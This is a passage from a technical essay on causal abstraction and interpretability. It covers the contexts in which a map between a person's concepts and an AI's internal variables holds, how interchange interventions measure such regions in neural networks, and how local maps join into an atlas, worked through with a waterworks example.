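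Restricting the context can also make a map valid when it lacks a variable people care about. In the previous section, the AI had no variable for consent, and its estimate of the value of comfort was wrong because consent made comfort more likely. Suppose that everyone in one hospital ward gets the same painkiller, so comfort there doesn't depend on consent. If half the patients have consented, half of the comfortable ones have too, and that share stays at half if the rest are made comfortable. The average from past records is therefore right inside this ward.

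*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) describes a learner that copies an expert driver but has no data on speed limits. The learner tends to average the expert's speeds, which could make it crash on winding roads or cause jams on highways. In heavy traffic, however, the expert's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so the learner can copy the expert. Copying the expert in general is possible only if it is possible in every context.

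Tikka and colleagues use the same idea to work out the effect of an action from passive records. In their example, a hidden factor L can influence both an action X and its outcome Y. When A = 0, L has no influence on X, so the records show the true effect of X. When A = 1, X has no effect on Y. The two contexts together give

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | A=0, X)·P(A=0) + P(Y | A=1)·P(A=1)

The standard rules for causal inference, which ignore contexts, cannot derive this effect at all.

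### A procedure for finding regions

For someone who can run the AI's model and change its variables, the derivation suggests four steps.

1. Choose candidate context variables. For an arrow into Y, these are Y's other direct causes, because only they can appear in its label.
2. Test which arrows vanish. Hold the candidates fixed, change the variable at the start of the arrow, and see whether the distribution of Y changes. In the waterworks, this means running pump 2 through its settings for each combination of pump 1 and the valve. The flow never changes with the valve shut, and always changes with it open.
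3. Merge the settings that have become interchangeable, first by dropping variables whose arrows have vanished, then by grouping the remaining settings with the same effect. Keep only the mergers that work for every covered variable.
4. Record the context and the interventions that leave it in place.

| Context | Pumps that still affect Y | States merged | Resulting map | Changes it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
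| Valve shut | Pump 1 | 9 into 3 | W = X1 | Both pumps |
| Valve open | Pumps 1 and 2 | 9 into 5 | W = X1 + X2 | Both pumps |
| Pump 2 off | Pump 1 | 6 into 3 | Either formula | Pump 1 and the valve |

The closest published relative of this procedure may be *CAMPs* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020), a method for robot planning. Earlier planning algorithms, described in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), had exploited context-specific independence since the 1990s, but *CAMPs* goes further and derives a simplified model directly from it. If a robot commits to staying out of certain rooms, its planner can drop the obstacles in those rooms from the model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) cites the 1996 paper, so others may have noticed the connection to causal abstraction.

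For each context, Chitnis and colleagues sample values of one variable and check whether those values change the distribution of another variable at the next time step. The candidate contexts are "and" and "or" combinations of variable settings up to a fixed length. The unrestricted context is always included so that the planner can fall back on the full problem. In the simplified model, any move that violates the context leads to a dead-end state with a reward of minus infinity, so the planner avoids it.

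They report that their method tolerates errors in the independences it finds, since errors at worst rule out some candidate simplifications. That is plausible for a planner, because they score each simplification by how well it does on training tasks, and one that dropped an important obstacle would score badly. Someone mapping human concepts usually has no such score. If too few samples make a dependence look absent, the map will leave out something that matters, and the procedure won't reveal the error.

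### Learning contexts from records

If one can't experiment on the model, one has to infer contexts from records of which variables vary together. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that takes a context variable chosen by the user and finds which variables are directly connected in each context. In the paper's example, latent heat flow feeds back on soil moisture when the soil is dry but not when it is wet.

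Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, extend the theory. Their results assume that:

- no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones;
- no causal loops exist within a single context or among the causes of the context variable;
- independences in the data come from missing arrows and not from effects that happen to cancel out.

If someone has recorded only some of an AI's internal variables, the first assumption is hard to defend. Even where all three assumptions hold, the recorded data may not be enough. Jamshidi and colleagues note that observational data cannot reveal every context-specific independence. Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, represent a model as a collection of graphs for different contexts. Different collections can imply the same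 independences but differ in the direction of some arrows, and data from interventions can rule out some of these collections.

Arrows can also seem to vanish because the records cover too few states. Rabel and colleagues give the example of a variable Y that depends on temperature only above freezing. In winter the temperature never rises above freezing, so Y doesn't vary with it and the arrow from temperature to Y seems to vanish, although the equation for Y is the same all year. They therefore define two graphs for each context. The descriptive graph includes only arrows that make a difference among the states recorded in that context, so it omits this arrow in winter. The physical graph uses the states recorded in all contexts and omits an arrow only if the context itself switches it off, so it includes this one.

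A map that ignores temperature in winter is good enough for an AI that only observes. If the AI can heat the area above freezing, the map fails, so the map's region should be "below freezing" instead of "winter". Rabel and colleagues prove that a context variable can change which variables directly affect Y only if it has an arrow to Y itself. So if we know that the season affects Y only through temperature, the arrow from temperature to Y must have vanished in winter because of missing data. The waterworks operator's logbook had the same problem, because the valve never made a difference to the recorded flow.

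### Contexts that give wrong answers

Defining a context by an effect of two variables can make them dependent even when neither affects the other. Suppose the valve is open, the pumps run independently, and someone studies only the days when the flow was 2. The pump settings on those days are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so knowing one pump's setting is enough to determine the other's. But turning pump 1 up from 0 to 1 would leave pump 2 at 2, so the flow would rise to 3.

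The same thing happens in the soil example if one analyses only the records from dry soil. Rain and latent heat become correlated because both affect soil moisture. Pooling all the records removes this false link but also hides the difference between dry and wet soil. Günther and colleagues therefore choose, for each test, between the pooled data and the data from one context. Rabel and colleagues prove that the pooled data are needed when both variables influence the context variable, and that the data from one context suffice otherwise. With this choice, the tests can miss that a link between two causes of the context variable disappears in one context, if it disappears only because that context lacks certain states.

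An intervention can also change the context. Suppose the valve in the waterworks shuts automatically when total pumping exceeds 3 units. The valve is then open at every pump setting except (2, 2), and map A is correct at the other eight. But an AI that can set both pumps can reach (2, 2) from any of those eight, and there the flow is 2 while map A gives 4. So no region exists where map A stays correct under every change to the pumps. If someone forbids (2, 2), map A stays correct under every remaining change, and its region includes all eight other settings.

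A context variable may also be only a marker for the factor that matters. In Xia and Bareinboim's drug model, a hidden factor determines both a patient's wealth and whether the drug works. Giving a poor patient money would put her in the "rich" context, and a map for rich patients would predict a 90% chance of recovery with both doses, but her actual chance would still be 10%. Tikka and colleagues' method can track such cases by treating an intervention as a context of its own. They give each variable a switch that, when on, deletes all the variable's usual incoming arrows. With the switch for wealth on, wealth no longer carries information about the hidden factor, so "rich" and "rich because someone gave her money" are different contexts.

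A context can fix an on-off variable at either value or leave it open, so 20 such variables give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, contexts. Many of these share the same graph, so Tikka and colleagues test only one context from each group that does. The waterworks has 48 contexts, since the valve can be open, shut or unspecified and each pump has three settings or none specified. These produce only four graphs, depending on whether the valve is shut and whether pump 2 is off. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that the number of graphs can't exceed 2 to the power of the number of arrows, which is 8 here. For a large model, that limit is still far too many graphs to check.

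Finally, the variable that marks the boundary of a region may have no human name. The person in the waterworks thinks only of supply, so her vocabulary doesn't include "the valve is shut". Neural networks have many such boundaries. Rabel and colleagues mention ReLU units, common components that output zero when their input is negative. Changes within that negative range don't affect anything downstream, but "this unit has a negative input" seldom matches a concept that people use. A human label such as "winter", used in place of the exact condition, can include states where the map fails.

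Sometimes nobody knows the context variable. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) addresses this case, in which an algorithm must infer both the graphs and which records belong to which context. Even if the algorithm succeeds, it has grouped only the existing records, and someone still has to find a condition that determines which group a new state belongs to. That condition can use the AI's own variables, so a program could check whether the map applies even if the person relying on it could not.

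## Measuring on which inputs a map holds in a neural network

The search for contexts in the previous section needs a causal graph with named variables. A neural network also has a causal graph, but its variables are hundreds or thousands of numbers per layer, and nobody knows in advance which of them correspond to a concept such as "the valve is open". Interpretability researchers therefore guess a simple algorithm that the network might be using and where in the network one of the algorithm's variables is represented. Then they change the values there and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The network is the low-level model, the algorithm is the high-level model, and the region of validity is a set of inputs.

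### Swapping an internal state between two inputs

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source.

1. Run the network on the source and record the contents of the chosen location.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that location with the recorded contents and let the later layers carry on from there.
3. Do the same in the high-level model: work out the variable's value for the source and put it into the calculation for the base.
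4. Compare the two answers.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives an example with a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The hypothesis is that the network stores P = X + Y at some location and later adds Z. If the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source input is 3 + 9 + 7, P is 6 for the base and 12 for the source. Replacing the base's value at that location with the source's should therefore change the answer from 14 to 12 + 8 = 20. (The paper adds 3 and 9 as 11 and gets 19.) Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer.

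A single successful swap is weak evidence, because the same swap would also give 20 (4 + 16) if the location held Y + Z instead. With 1 + 1 + 1 as the base and 2 + 2 + 5 as the source, the two hypotheses predict 5 and 8, so this pair can distinguish them.

Researchers swap in recorded states instead of arbitrary ones because each recorded state came from a known input, for which the high-level model gives a value of P. An arbitrary list of numbers might not correspond to any value of P. Because IIA uses only recorded states, it doesn't test states that no input produces.

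A variable is seldom stored in a single neuron, so researchers also need a way to find where it is. Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activation vector, replaces a fixed number of the rotated coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the answers after these swaps match the high-level model as often as possible, while the network itself stays unchanged. Because training optimizes for IIA, the score only counts as evidence on pairs of inputs that weren't used in training.

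### Why a score of 0.78 leaves the region open

IIA is an average over pairs of inputs. A score of 0.78 could mean that every kind of swap fails 22% of the time, in which case the map is reliable nowhere. It could also mean that all swaps succeed within some large set of inputs and many fail elsewhere.

We can work out the score for the logic task from the first section, in which a network computes "(o1 and o2) or o3". Each of o1, o2 and o3 is true for half of the inputs. We write o4 for "o1 and o2", which is true for a quarter of them. The hypothesis is that a certain location holds the final answer, so after a swap the network should give the source's answer. If the location really holds only o3, the network instead combines the source's o3 with the base's o4.

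- If the source's o3 is true, which happens half the time, the network answers "true", as the hypothesis predicts.
- If the source's o3 is false, the network answers with the base's o4, while the hypothesis predicts the source's o4. These agree whenever the two inputs have the same o4, with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8.

The expected score is therefore

IIA = 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 ≈ 0.81

Li and colleagues measured an average score of about 0.78, and a separate search found o3 at the same location. On inputs where o4 is false, the expected score is 1. So a map that fails about one test in five can be exactly right for three quarters of the inputs, and the average alone does not show this.

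### Assigning a different algorithm to each group of inputs

*Combining Causal Models* handles intermediate scores by letting the high-level model vary with the input. Its main test case is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs.

The researchers wrote down seven candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable P. In three, P is one of the numbers; in another three, it is the sum of two numbers; and in the last, it is the total. The last is trivial because its P is the answer, so it doesn't specify any steps in between. The researchers looked for each P in each of the network's 12 layers, using subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, and got similar results for all three sizes.

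The researchers could locate each number separately up to about layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, every candidate except the trivial one had a middling score. X + Y scored higher there than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has seen X, but not Z, when it processes Y. They conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

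A combined model gives each group of inputs its own algorithm. For instance, the network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. (This is the paper's illustration of the idea and not something it found.) To find the groups from test results, the researchers used a greedy procedure:

1. For each candidate, make a graph with the inputs as its points. The line between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, ½ if only one direction succeeds, and 0 if neither does.
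2. Sort the inputs by how well connected they are, and add them to a group as long as the average weight within the group stays at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Let the candidate with the largest group keep it, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Give any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The threshold sets how faithful the explanation must be, and the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model measures how strong it is. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but explains nothing. The explanation is strongest when a single algorithm covers every input, but its faithfulness is then limited to that algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

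At layer 7 of the adding network, combined models explained more inputs than their component models did alone when the threshold was 0.9 or higher. The combination of all the candidates explained the most. At a threshold of 0.8, single and combined models did equally well.

The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions of the form OP1(OP2(X) B OP3(Y)), where each OP is "not" or nothing, and B is "and" or "or". There are 64 inputs. A network could evaluate the expression from the inside out, or first push the outer "not" inwards, turning "not (X and Y)" into "not X or not Y". The candidates were single steps from these two methods. With a threshold of 1, the researchers found the following at layer 10.

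| Candidate variables | Inputs explained with no failed swaps |
|---|---|
| Any one alone | About half or less |
| X or OP2, combined with OP2(X) | 75% (48 of 64) |
| OP2, combined with OP1(OP2(X)) | 88% (56 of 64) |

At a threshold of 0.8, every candidate covered all 64 inputs on its own. Allowing one failure in five therefore hid a boundary that excluded about half the inputs or more when no failures were allowed.

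A candidate can reach the figure of one half without any real test. For example, one candidate's variable is OP2. On the 32 inputs where OP2 is "not", both inputs in a swap always have the same OP2, so the swap should change nothing. If the location contains nothing else that affects the answer, all these swaps will succeed, whether or not the network uses the location. Some of the 75% and 88% may have arisen the same way. So besides the IIA within a region, it's worth counting the informative swaps, which are those where the predicted answer differs from the base's original answer.

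The greedy procedure also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. The combined model still makes predictions when the source and base belong to different groups, but the procedure doesn't use them to choose the groups. Finally, the procedure returns a list of inputs, which may be enough when there are only 64, but a larger set would require a rule for deciding which group a new input belongs to.

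### Regions as groups of interchangeable inputs

Li and colleagues add such a rule. They build an interchangeability graph, which connects two inputs only if swaps succeed in both directions. A map holds without exception on a set of inputs if every two of them are connected, which makes the set a clique. A clique matches the definition of a region of validity because it covers both the states (the inputs in the set) and the changes (any swap of the mapped variable between them).

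Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a high-level variable and find a candidate location for it, by distributed alignment search or by swapping a whole activation vector.
3. Test all pairs of inputs and look for large groups, or buckets, in which nearly all pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

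In step 3, Li and colleagues accept a bucket if at least 98% of its pairs are connected, since a few failures could otherwise break up a large region. Finding the largest clique exactly is NP-hard, so they again search greedily. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keep adding whichever input leaves the bucket most densely connected, until any addition would bring the share of connected pairs below 98%. They keep the largest resulting bucket and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

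For step 4, they train a classifier on 80% of the inputs and test it on the other 20%. The classifier can use labels that people understand, such as whether o1 is true. It can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. A penalty on the classifier's weights limits how many features it uses. Such a classifier could also flag inputs that fall outside every region.

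In the logic task, the search put inputs with o4 false in one bucket and inputs with o4 true in another. Classifiers based on the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 and classifiers based on autoencoder features both predicted the buckets, and they largely agreed. Because the buckets differed in o4, Li and colleagues improved the high-level model by adding o4 as a variable, and they found a location for it at a later position in the text, with a nearly perfect score. An earlier location matched o4 only partly, so they repeated the procedure there. In the resulting main bucket, o1 was always false.

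These two rounds recovered the whole formula. They also showed that the network computes "(o1 and o2) or o3" rather than "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so checking answers alone could not have distinguished them.

**Entity binding.** Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked a question such as who filled the cup. It answered correctly more than 98% of the time. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. An earlier study had found that this works for statements near the start or end of the list, but much less well for those in the middle.

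Using 512 prompts, Li and colleagues found that only 24% of prompt pairs were connected. The main bucket mostly contained questions about the first three statements and the last one. If questions about all ten positions are equally common, pairs within this group make up 16% of all pairs, so they could account for most of the connections.

A classifier that used only position achieved an IIA of 90% within the bucket, with 81% of pairs connected. (This is the share expected if the two directions of a swap fail independently, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.) A classifier based on autoencoder features achieved 98%, with 97% of pairs connected. The gap suggests that position only approximates the true boundary, as "winter" did for "below freezing" in the previous section. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many inputs each classifier admits, because a stricter classifier can improve its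 score by admitting fewer.

**Factual recall.** The hypothesis was that a location in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, holds the language spoken in a city. The search looked for a location where swapping the contents would change the language the model gives for the city, but not its answers about country, continent, time zone and coordinates. On new pairs, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected. The search for buckets still found one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, while the other cities formed a diffuse remainder. The classifier assigned cities to these buckets with 90% accuracy.

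The map doesn't work in any useful sense in these two buckets. When both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is still English, so the swap isn't informative. A location with no influence on the model's answers about language would score 100% within each language and fail between languages, which is close to the pattern Li and colleagues found. They conclude that the learned subspace isolates the concept only by collapsing it into a few clusters.

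Counting informative swaps shows that some experiments test their regions better than others. The last column of the table is calculated from each task's set-up, assuming for entity binding that the four positions are equally common.

| Region | Agreement inside it | Swaps that should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic task, o4 false | At least 98% of pairs connected | Half |
| Logic task, o4 true | High | None, since every answer is "true" |
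| Entity binding, positions 1–3 and 10 | 90% IIA | Three quarters |
| Factual recall, English-speaking cities | About 98% IIA | None, since every answer is "English" |

### Choosing a region after seeing the failures

If a researcher sees which tests fail and then draws a boundary around the successes, the map will score well inside that boundary. Suppose that a map had nothing to do with the network, and each pair drawn from 512 inputs passed or failed by coin toss. The largest group in which every pair passes would still typically have about 13 inputs. Chance could therefore explain a small region, especially after a search over many candidate variables, layers and subspaces. It cannot explain a region as large as the one in the entity-binding task, which contains roughly two fifths of the inputs.

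The classifier offers some protection, because researchers can use it to pick new inputs and run swaps between them. If the region was an accident, these swaps will fail about as often as swaps elsewhere. However, this works only for new inputs of the same kind. The entity-binding prompts all came from one template, with 20 names, 20 containers and 20 drinks, so the test cannot show whether the boundary stays in the same place for sentences of a different form.

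### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A more basic objection concerns the map itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do;
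- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason, roughly, is that a layer that preserves the whole input also preserves everything one could calculate from it. A sufficiently flexible map can calculate the algorithm's variable from that layer and, after a swap, output a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

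Sutter and colleagues also tested this on the Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights and got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, even though those models had learned nothing and so could not contain the algorithm. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's own accuracy more closely during training and approached 100% only once training was complete.

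The flexible maps had limits. In a simpler task, the map never got above about 50% for one of the three algorithms, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. When the test sentences contained names the map hadn't seen in training, IIA was low. Sutter and colleagues therefore think interpretability researchers should pay more attention to whether a map generalizes.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the experiments by Li and colleagues, which swap whole vectors or use rotations, or to the adding and Boolean experiments, which also use rotations. But dividing the inputs into regions brings back some of the flexibility. A combined model uses a different rotation for each region, which makes the overall map non-linear, and with one region per input it would be a lookup table. The waterworks has 18 states, so a map with 18 regions could match any human concept to it.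 The number of regions and the number of inputs in each are therefore as important as the score. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights is a useful comparison, because any region found there can't be the result of what the network has learned.

Linear maps can also miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts this way. A low score for a linear map could therefore mean that the AI lacks the concept, or that the map cannot express how the AI encodes it. So linear maps may make regions look smaller than they are, and very flexible maps may show regions where none exist. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing between linear and more flexible maps, and recommend deciding case by case.

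### Testing a map over a range of environments

Even a map that passes tests on new inputs may fail when conditions change. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, measure this with an error that covers a chosen set of environments. An environment here is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. For each environment and each intervention, they compare the distributions that result from the two routes in the abstraction condition. They average the distance between them over the interventions, and then take the worst environment in the set:

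error = max over environments ρ of the average over interventions i of D( τ[P_L under i], P_H under ω(i) )

where both distributions depend on ρ. With one environment in the set, this corresponds to the condition of Rubenstein and colleagues, and with all possible environments to the stricter one of Beckers and Halpern.

Suppose that in the waterworks each pump setting is equally likely and the valve is shut with probability q, independently of the pumps. Map A overstates the flow by S·X2, which averages q units. If the valve has always been open, the average error in the records is 0. If q could be as high as 0.2, the largest average error is 0.2 units. Over all possible environments, the largest average error is 2 units, which occurs when pump 2 always runs at full power with the valve shut.

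Felekis and colleagues define the set of environments by distance from the observed data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. To learn the map, they alternate between shifting the data, within the permitted distance, to make the error as large as possible and adjusting the map to reduce that error. They prove an upper limit on the worst-case error, which grows with the size of the map's coefficients because large coefficients amplify any shift in the low-level variables.

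The permitted distance must be large enough for the set to include the true environment. Felekis and colleagues prove how large that is for a given number of samples. Halving the distance takes about 2^d times as much data, where d is the number of variables. That is 64 times as much for their lung-cancer simulation, which has six low-level variables, and far more than anyone could collect for a layer of a language model.

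Their results also depend heavily on this distance. On pictures of coloured digits with heavy noise, the robust map had an error of 215 at the theoretical distance and 48 at the distance that worked best, compared with 471 for the best rival method. On real data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 268, compared with 320 for a map that ignored shifts, but the results varied so much between test sets that these differences mean little. In a version of the lung-cancer simulation where some interventions had the wrong high-level counterparts, the robust map had an error of 459 at the theoretical distance, compared with 306 for the map that ignored shifts. Picking the distance that works best requires data from the changed conditions, which someone preparing for an unknown change doesn't have. In the linear simulations, the robust map was slightly worse when nothing changed.

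This method complements the search for regions, which finds buckets of inputs on which a map works but gives no guarantee about new conditions. The worst-case error gives a guarantee for a whole set of conditions, but it is an average within each condition, so it does not identify the states where the map fails. The method also assumes linear maps, known causal graphs and a known translation of interventions. For the internal states of a language model, the graph of the computation is known, but the other two assumptions would need checking.

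### From small tasks to a model of the world

These experiments involve one or two variables at a time, on tasks that fit in a short prompt. Li and colleagues note that several interacting variables, each with its own small errors, could make large regions hard to find. The number of runs needed to try every swap in both directions also grows quickly, from 261,632 for 512 inputs to about a trillion for a million inputs. Once a classifier has proposed a region, a random sample of pairs from it is enough to estimate its IIA, but finding the region by sampling is harder.

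Keeping only inputs that the network answers correctly is a sensible way to separate errors in the map from errors in the network. It also means that every region in the bucketing experiments consists of inputs on which the network and its testers agree about the answer. Translating between a person's model of the world and an AI's also requires a map for inputs on which they disagree, either because the AI is wrong or because it has information that the person lacks.

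A swap changes the network's internal state but not the world. If an AI shuts a valve, its next input will describe a waterworks with the valve shut, which may lie in a different region of inputs. Swaps alone therefore can't show whether a map will still hold after the AI acts.

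## Joining local maps into one atlas

A search for regions usually produces several maps, each valid in some region. Whether they can be combined into one translation depends on how they relate in the states where they overlap.

### Overlaps, translations and atlases

The terms for this come from geometry. No single flat sheet can show the whole Earth without a tear somewhere, so an atlas uses many sheets. Neighbouring sheets show some of the same land, and a rule matches the grid squares on one with the grid squares on the other. For local maps:

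- The overlap of two maps is the set of states that lie in both regions of validity.
- A translation is a function that turns the value one map gives into the value the other gives, for every state in the overlap.
- An atlas is a set of local maps with translations for their overlaps.
- A global map is a single map over all the regions that matches each local map within its own region.

In geometry the matching works in both directions, because every sheet shows exact positions. Local maps between world models discard information, some more than others. If one map gives the water supply in units and another records only whether the taps run, we can work out from the supply whether the taps run, but we can't work out the supply from whether they run. A translation from one map to another exists only if any two states in the overlap that have the same value under the first map also have the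 same value under the second.

Sheaf theory studies such joins, and Mahadevan (2022), in *On The Universality of Diagrams for Causal Inference*, describes it as the study of how to build a globally consistent model by "collating" local pieces. If the maps are functions that assign values to states, and they agree wherever they overlap, exactly one function on the combined region matches all of them. This is because each state takes its value from any map that covers it, and the choice of map makes no difference. Agreement on overlaps doesn't guarantee the same result for probabilities, or for translations around a loop of maps, which the next section covers.

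### Comparing maps on their overlap

Joining a set of maps takes four steps.

1. Test every map on every state, including states that another map already covers, and list the overlaps.
2. On each overlap, compare the values of the variables that both maps cover.
3. Where the values differ, look for a translation, such as a change of unit or label.
4. If every difference has a translation, settle on one set of units and labels and build the global map.

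The methods for finding regions in neural networks skip the first step. Both the combined models and the buckets of Li and colleagues are built by removing inputs from the search once they are assigned to a group, so the regions never overlap. This works for explaining as many inputs as possible, but it leaves no shared inputs on which to compare the maps. To join the maps afterwards, one has to test each map on the inputs assigned to the others.

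Finding the conversion between two maps' units requires varied states in their overlap. Suppose map B gives the supply in litres, with 10 litres to a unit. When pump 2 is off, map A gives 0, 1 or 2 and map B gives 0, 10 or 20, so multiplying by 10 converts A's values to B's. But if the operator had only run pump 1 at setting 1 while pump 2 was off, the overlap in the records would contain a single pair of values, 1 and 10. Multiplying by 10 and adding 9 would fit that pair equally well, but for a supply of 2 units they give 20 and 11 litres.

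If no translation can resolve a disagreement between two maps, someone has claimed too large a region for at least one of them. For example, if someone claims that map A holds in all 18 states, its overlap with map B grows to 12 states, and the maps disagree on the 6 where the valve is shut and pump 2 is running. The disagreement reveals the mistake without a flow measurement, but it doesn't show which map is wrong.

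Agreement between maps is weaker evidence. If the main bursts while pump 2 is off, maps A and B still agree, but both are wrong whenever pump 1 is running, because both assume an intact pipe. Agreement supports two maps only to the extent that they rest on different assumptions.

### The joined map of the waterworks

Maps A and B overlap on the 6 states with pump 2 off. Both give W = X1 there, so they join into

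W = X1 + (1 − S)·X2

This formula reduces to map A when the valve is open and to map B when it is shut. It is correct in all 18 states, and it stays correct under changes that would make either map fail on its own.

| Changes the map must withstand | Overlap of A and B | States that A or B covers | States that the joined map covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or pump 1 only | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Both pumps | 0 | 18 | 18 |
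| Pump 1 and the valve | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Any single change to a pump or the valve | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Any combination of changes | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The improvement comes from putting the valve into the formula. Under map A, shutting the valve translated to doing nothing. Under the joined map, shutting it when the pumps are at (1, 2) translates to lowering W from 3 to 1, which is what happens to the flow. (As before, this treats the change as one made at a known state, with the pumps held at their current settings.)

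Switching between two maps therefore differs from having a joined map, even though both give the same values. A system that uses map A until the valve shuts and then switches to map B is correct both before and after. But when it considers whether to shut the valve, it is still using map A, which predicts that nothing will happen. It needs the joined map to predict the effect of moving between regions.

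The second row shows that the overlap depends on the required changes as well as on the states. If the maps must stay correct under changes to both pumps, map A is valid only in states with the valve open and map B only in states with it shut. Together these regions include every state, but they don't overlap, so the maps can be compared only by dropping the requirement and using the 6 states where both happen to be right.

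### When the person also has a concept of the valve

So far the person's model contains only the supply and the flow. Suppose she also has a variable V for whether the valve is open. The low-level variable S must then contribute to both of her variables V and W.

Constructive abstraction doesn't allow this overlap, because it assigns each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. The causal embeddings described earlier let a map skip some variables on both sides, but they have the same restriction. So the maps join as functions, but the joined map is not a standard abstraction.

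The problem appears when she asks what shutting the valve does. With the valve open, the pump settings (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give a supply of 3. Shutting the valve lowers the supply to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. No equation for W in terms of V and the earlier supply can give both answers.

She could instead keep V and replace W with another summary of the two pumps, which would make the groups separate again. But to predict the flow, that summary must determine both X1 + X2, which she needs when the valve is open, and X1, which she needs when it is shut. Together these determine X2, which means the summary would have to record both pump settings. So she must give up the valve as a concept of her own, learn about the individual pumps, or accept a model that can't predict the effect of shutting the valve.

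### When the pieces agree but don't settle the whole

When both maps take the same low-level state as input, that state determines the value of every covered variable, so the joined values are unique. Often the maps come from separate studies that recorded different variables, and then there may be many ways to join them. Statisticians call this the marginal problem, and *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) traces work on it back to 1940.

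Three fair coins, X, Y and Z, illustrate the difficulty. One study records X and Y, and another records Y and Z. In each study the two recorded coins are independent. Y comes up heads half the time in both, so the studies agree where they overlap. But Z could always match X, always differ from it, or be independent of it, and all three possibilities fit both studies.

Whether this matters depends on what people value. Let X be comfort and Z consent, with heads counting as 1. If a person's utility is X + Z, the expected utility is 1 in all three cases. If it is X·Z, because she values comfort only with consent, the expected utility is 0.5 when the two always match, 0.25 when they are independent and 0 when they always differ. So even with a good local map for each concept, the value of their combination could remain almost entirely unknown.

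Causal assumptions can close some of the gap. Janzing (2018), in *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension*, considers merging two pairs of variables into a chain, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. If nothing else connects them, X tells us nothing about Z beyond what Y tells us, and

P(X, Z) = sum over y of P(X, Y = y) · P(Z | Y = y)

So causal models of the pieces may determine a unique joint model even when their probabilities alone do not, provided that the data contain no special coincidences. That answer depends on the assumption that there are no other connections, which can't be tested with either study's data because neither study recorded X and Z together.

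Requiring local models to fit together can also rule out some of them. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, study a variable Z with two causes, X and Y, when nobody has observed all three together. They show that many models of how one cause affects Z fit the data on that cause but can't be part of any joint model that also fits the data on the other.

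The lamp example from the discussion of contexts shows why. Records of the switch and the lamp fit two models equally well: the switch does nothing, or the switch and a hidden coin together decide whether the lamp is lit. Suppose someone else has recorded a timer, set independently of the switch, and found that the lamp is lit exactly when the timer is on. Then the switch can't make a difference, which rules out the model with the coin. This matters for an AI that might otherwise try to control the lamp with the switch.

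*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) defines a way to merge whole causal models that are compatible. The merged model keeps the causal paths of each expert's model, and the order of merging makes no difference. It also keeps every answer that an expert's model gave about its own variables, provided that outside factors which appear only in the other model stay at their default values. This condition works like a region of validity. Someone who believes that the flow is X1 + X2 has, in effect, a model with the valve open by default, so her answers hold in the merged model only while the valve stays open.

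### Maps at different levels of detail

Each of these results assumes that the pieces describe their shared variables in the same way. Schooltink and Zennaro extend the marginal problem to pieces that describe them differently. In their forest example, one study has a single variable for deer and the other counts red deer and fallow deer separately, so the studies share a variable only after the second study's two counts are added together.

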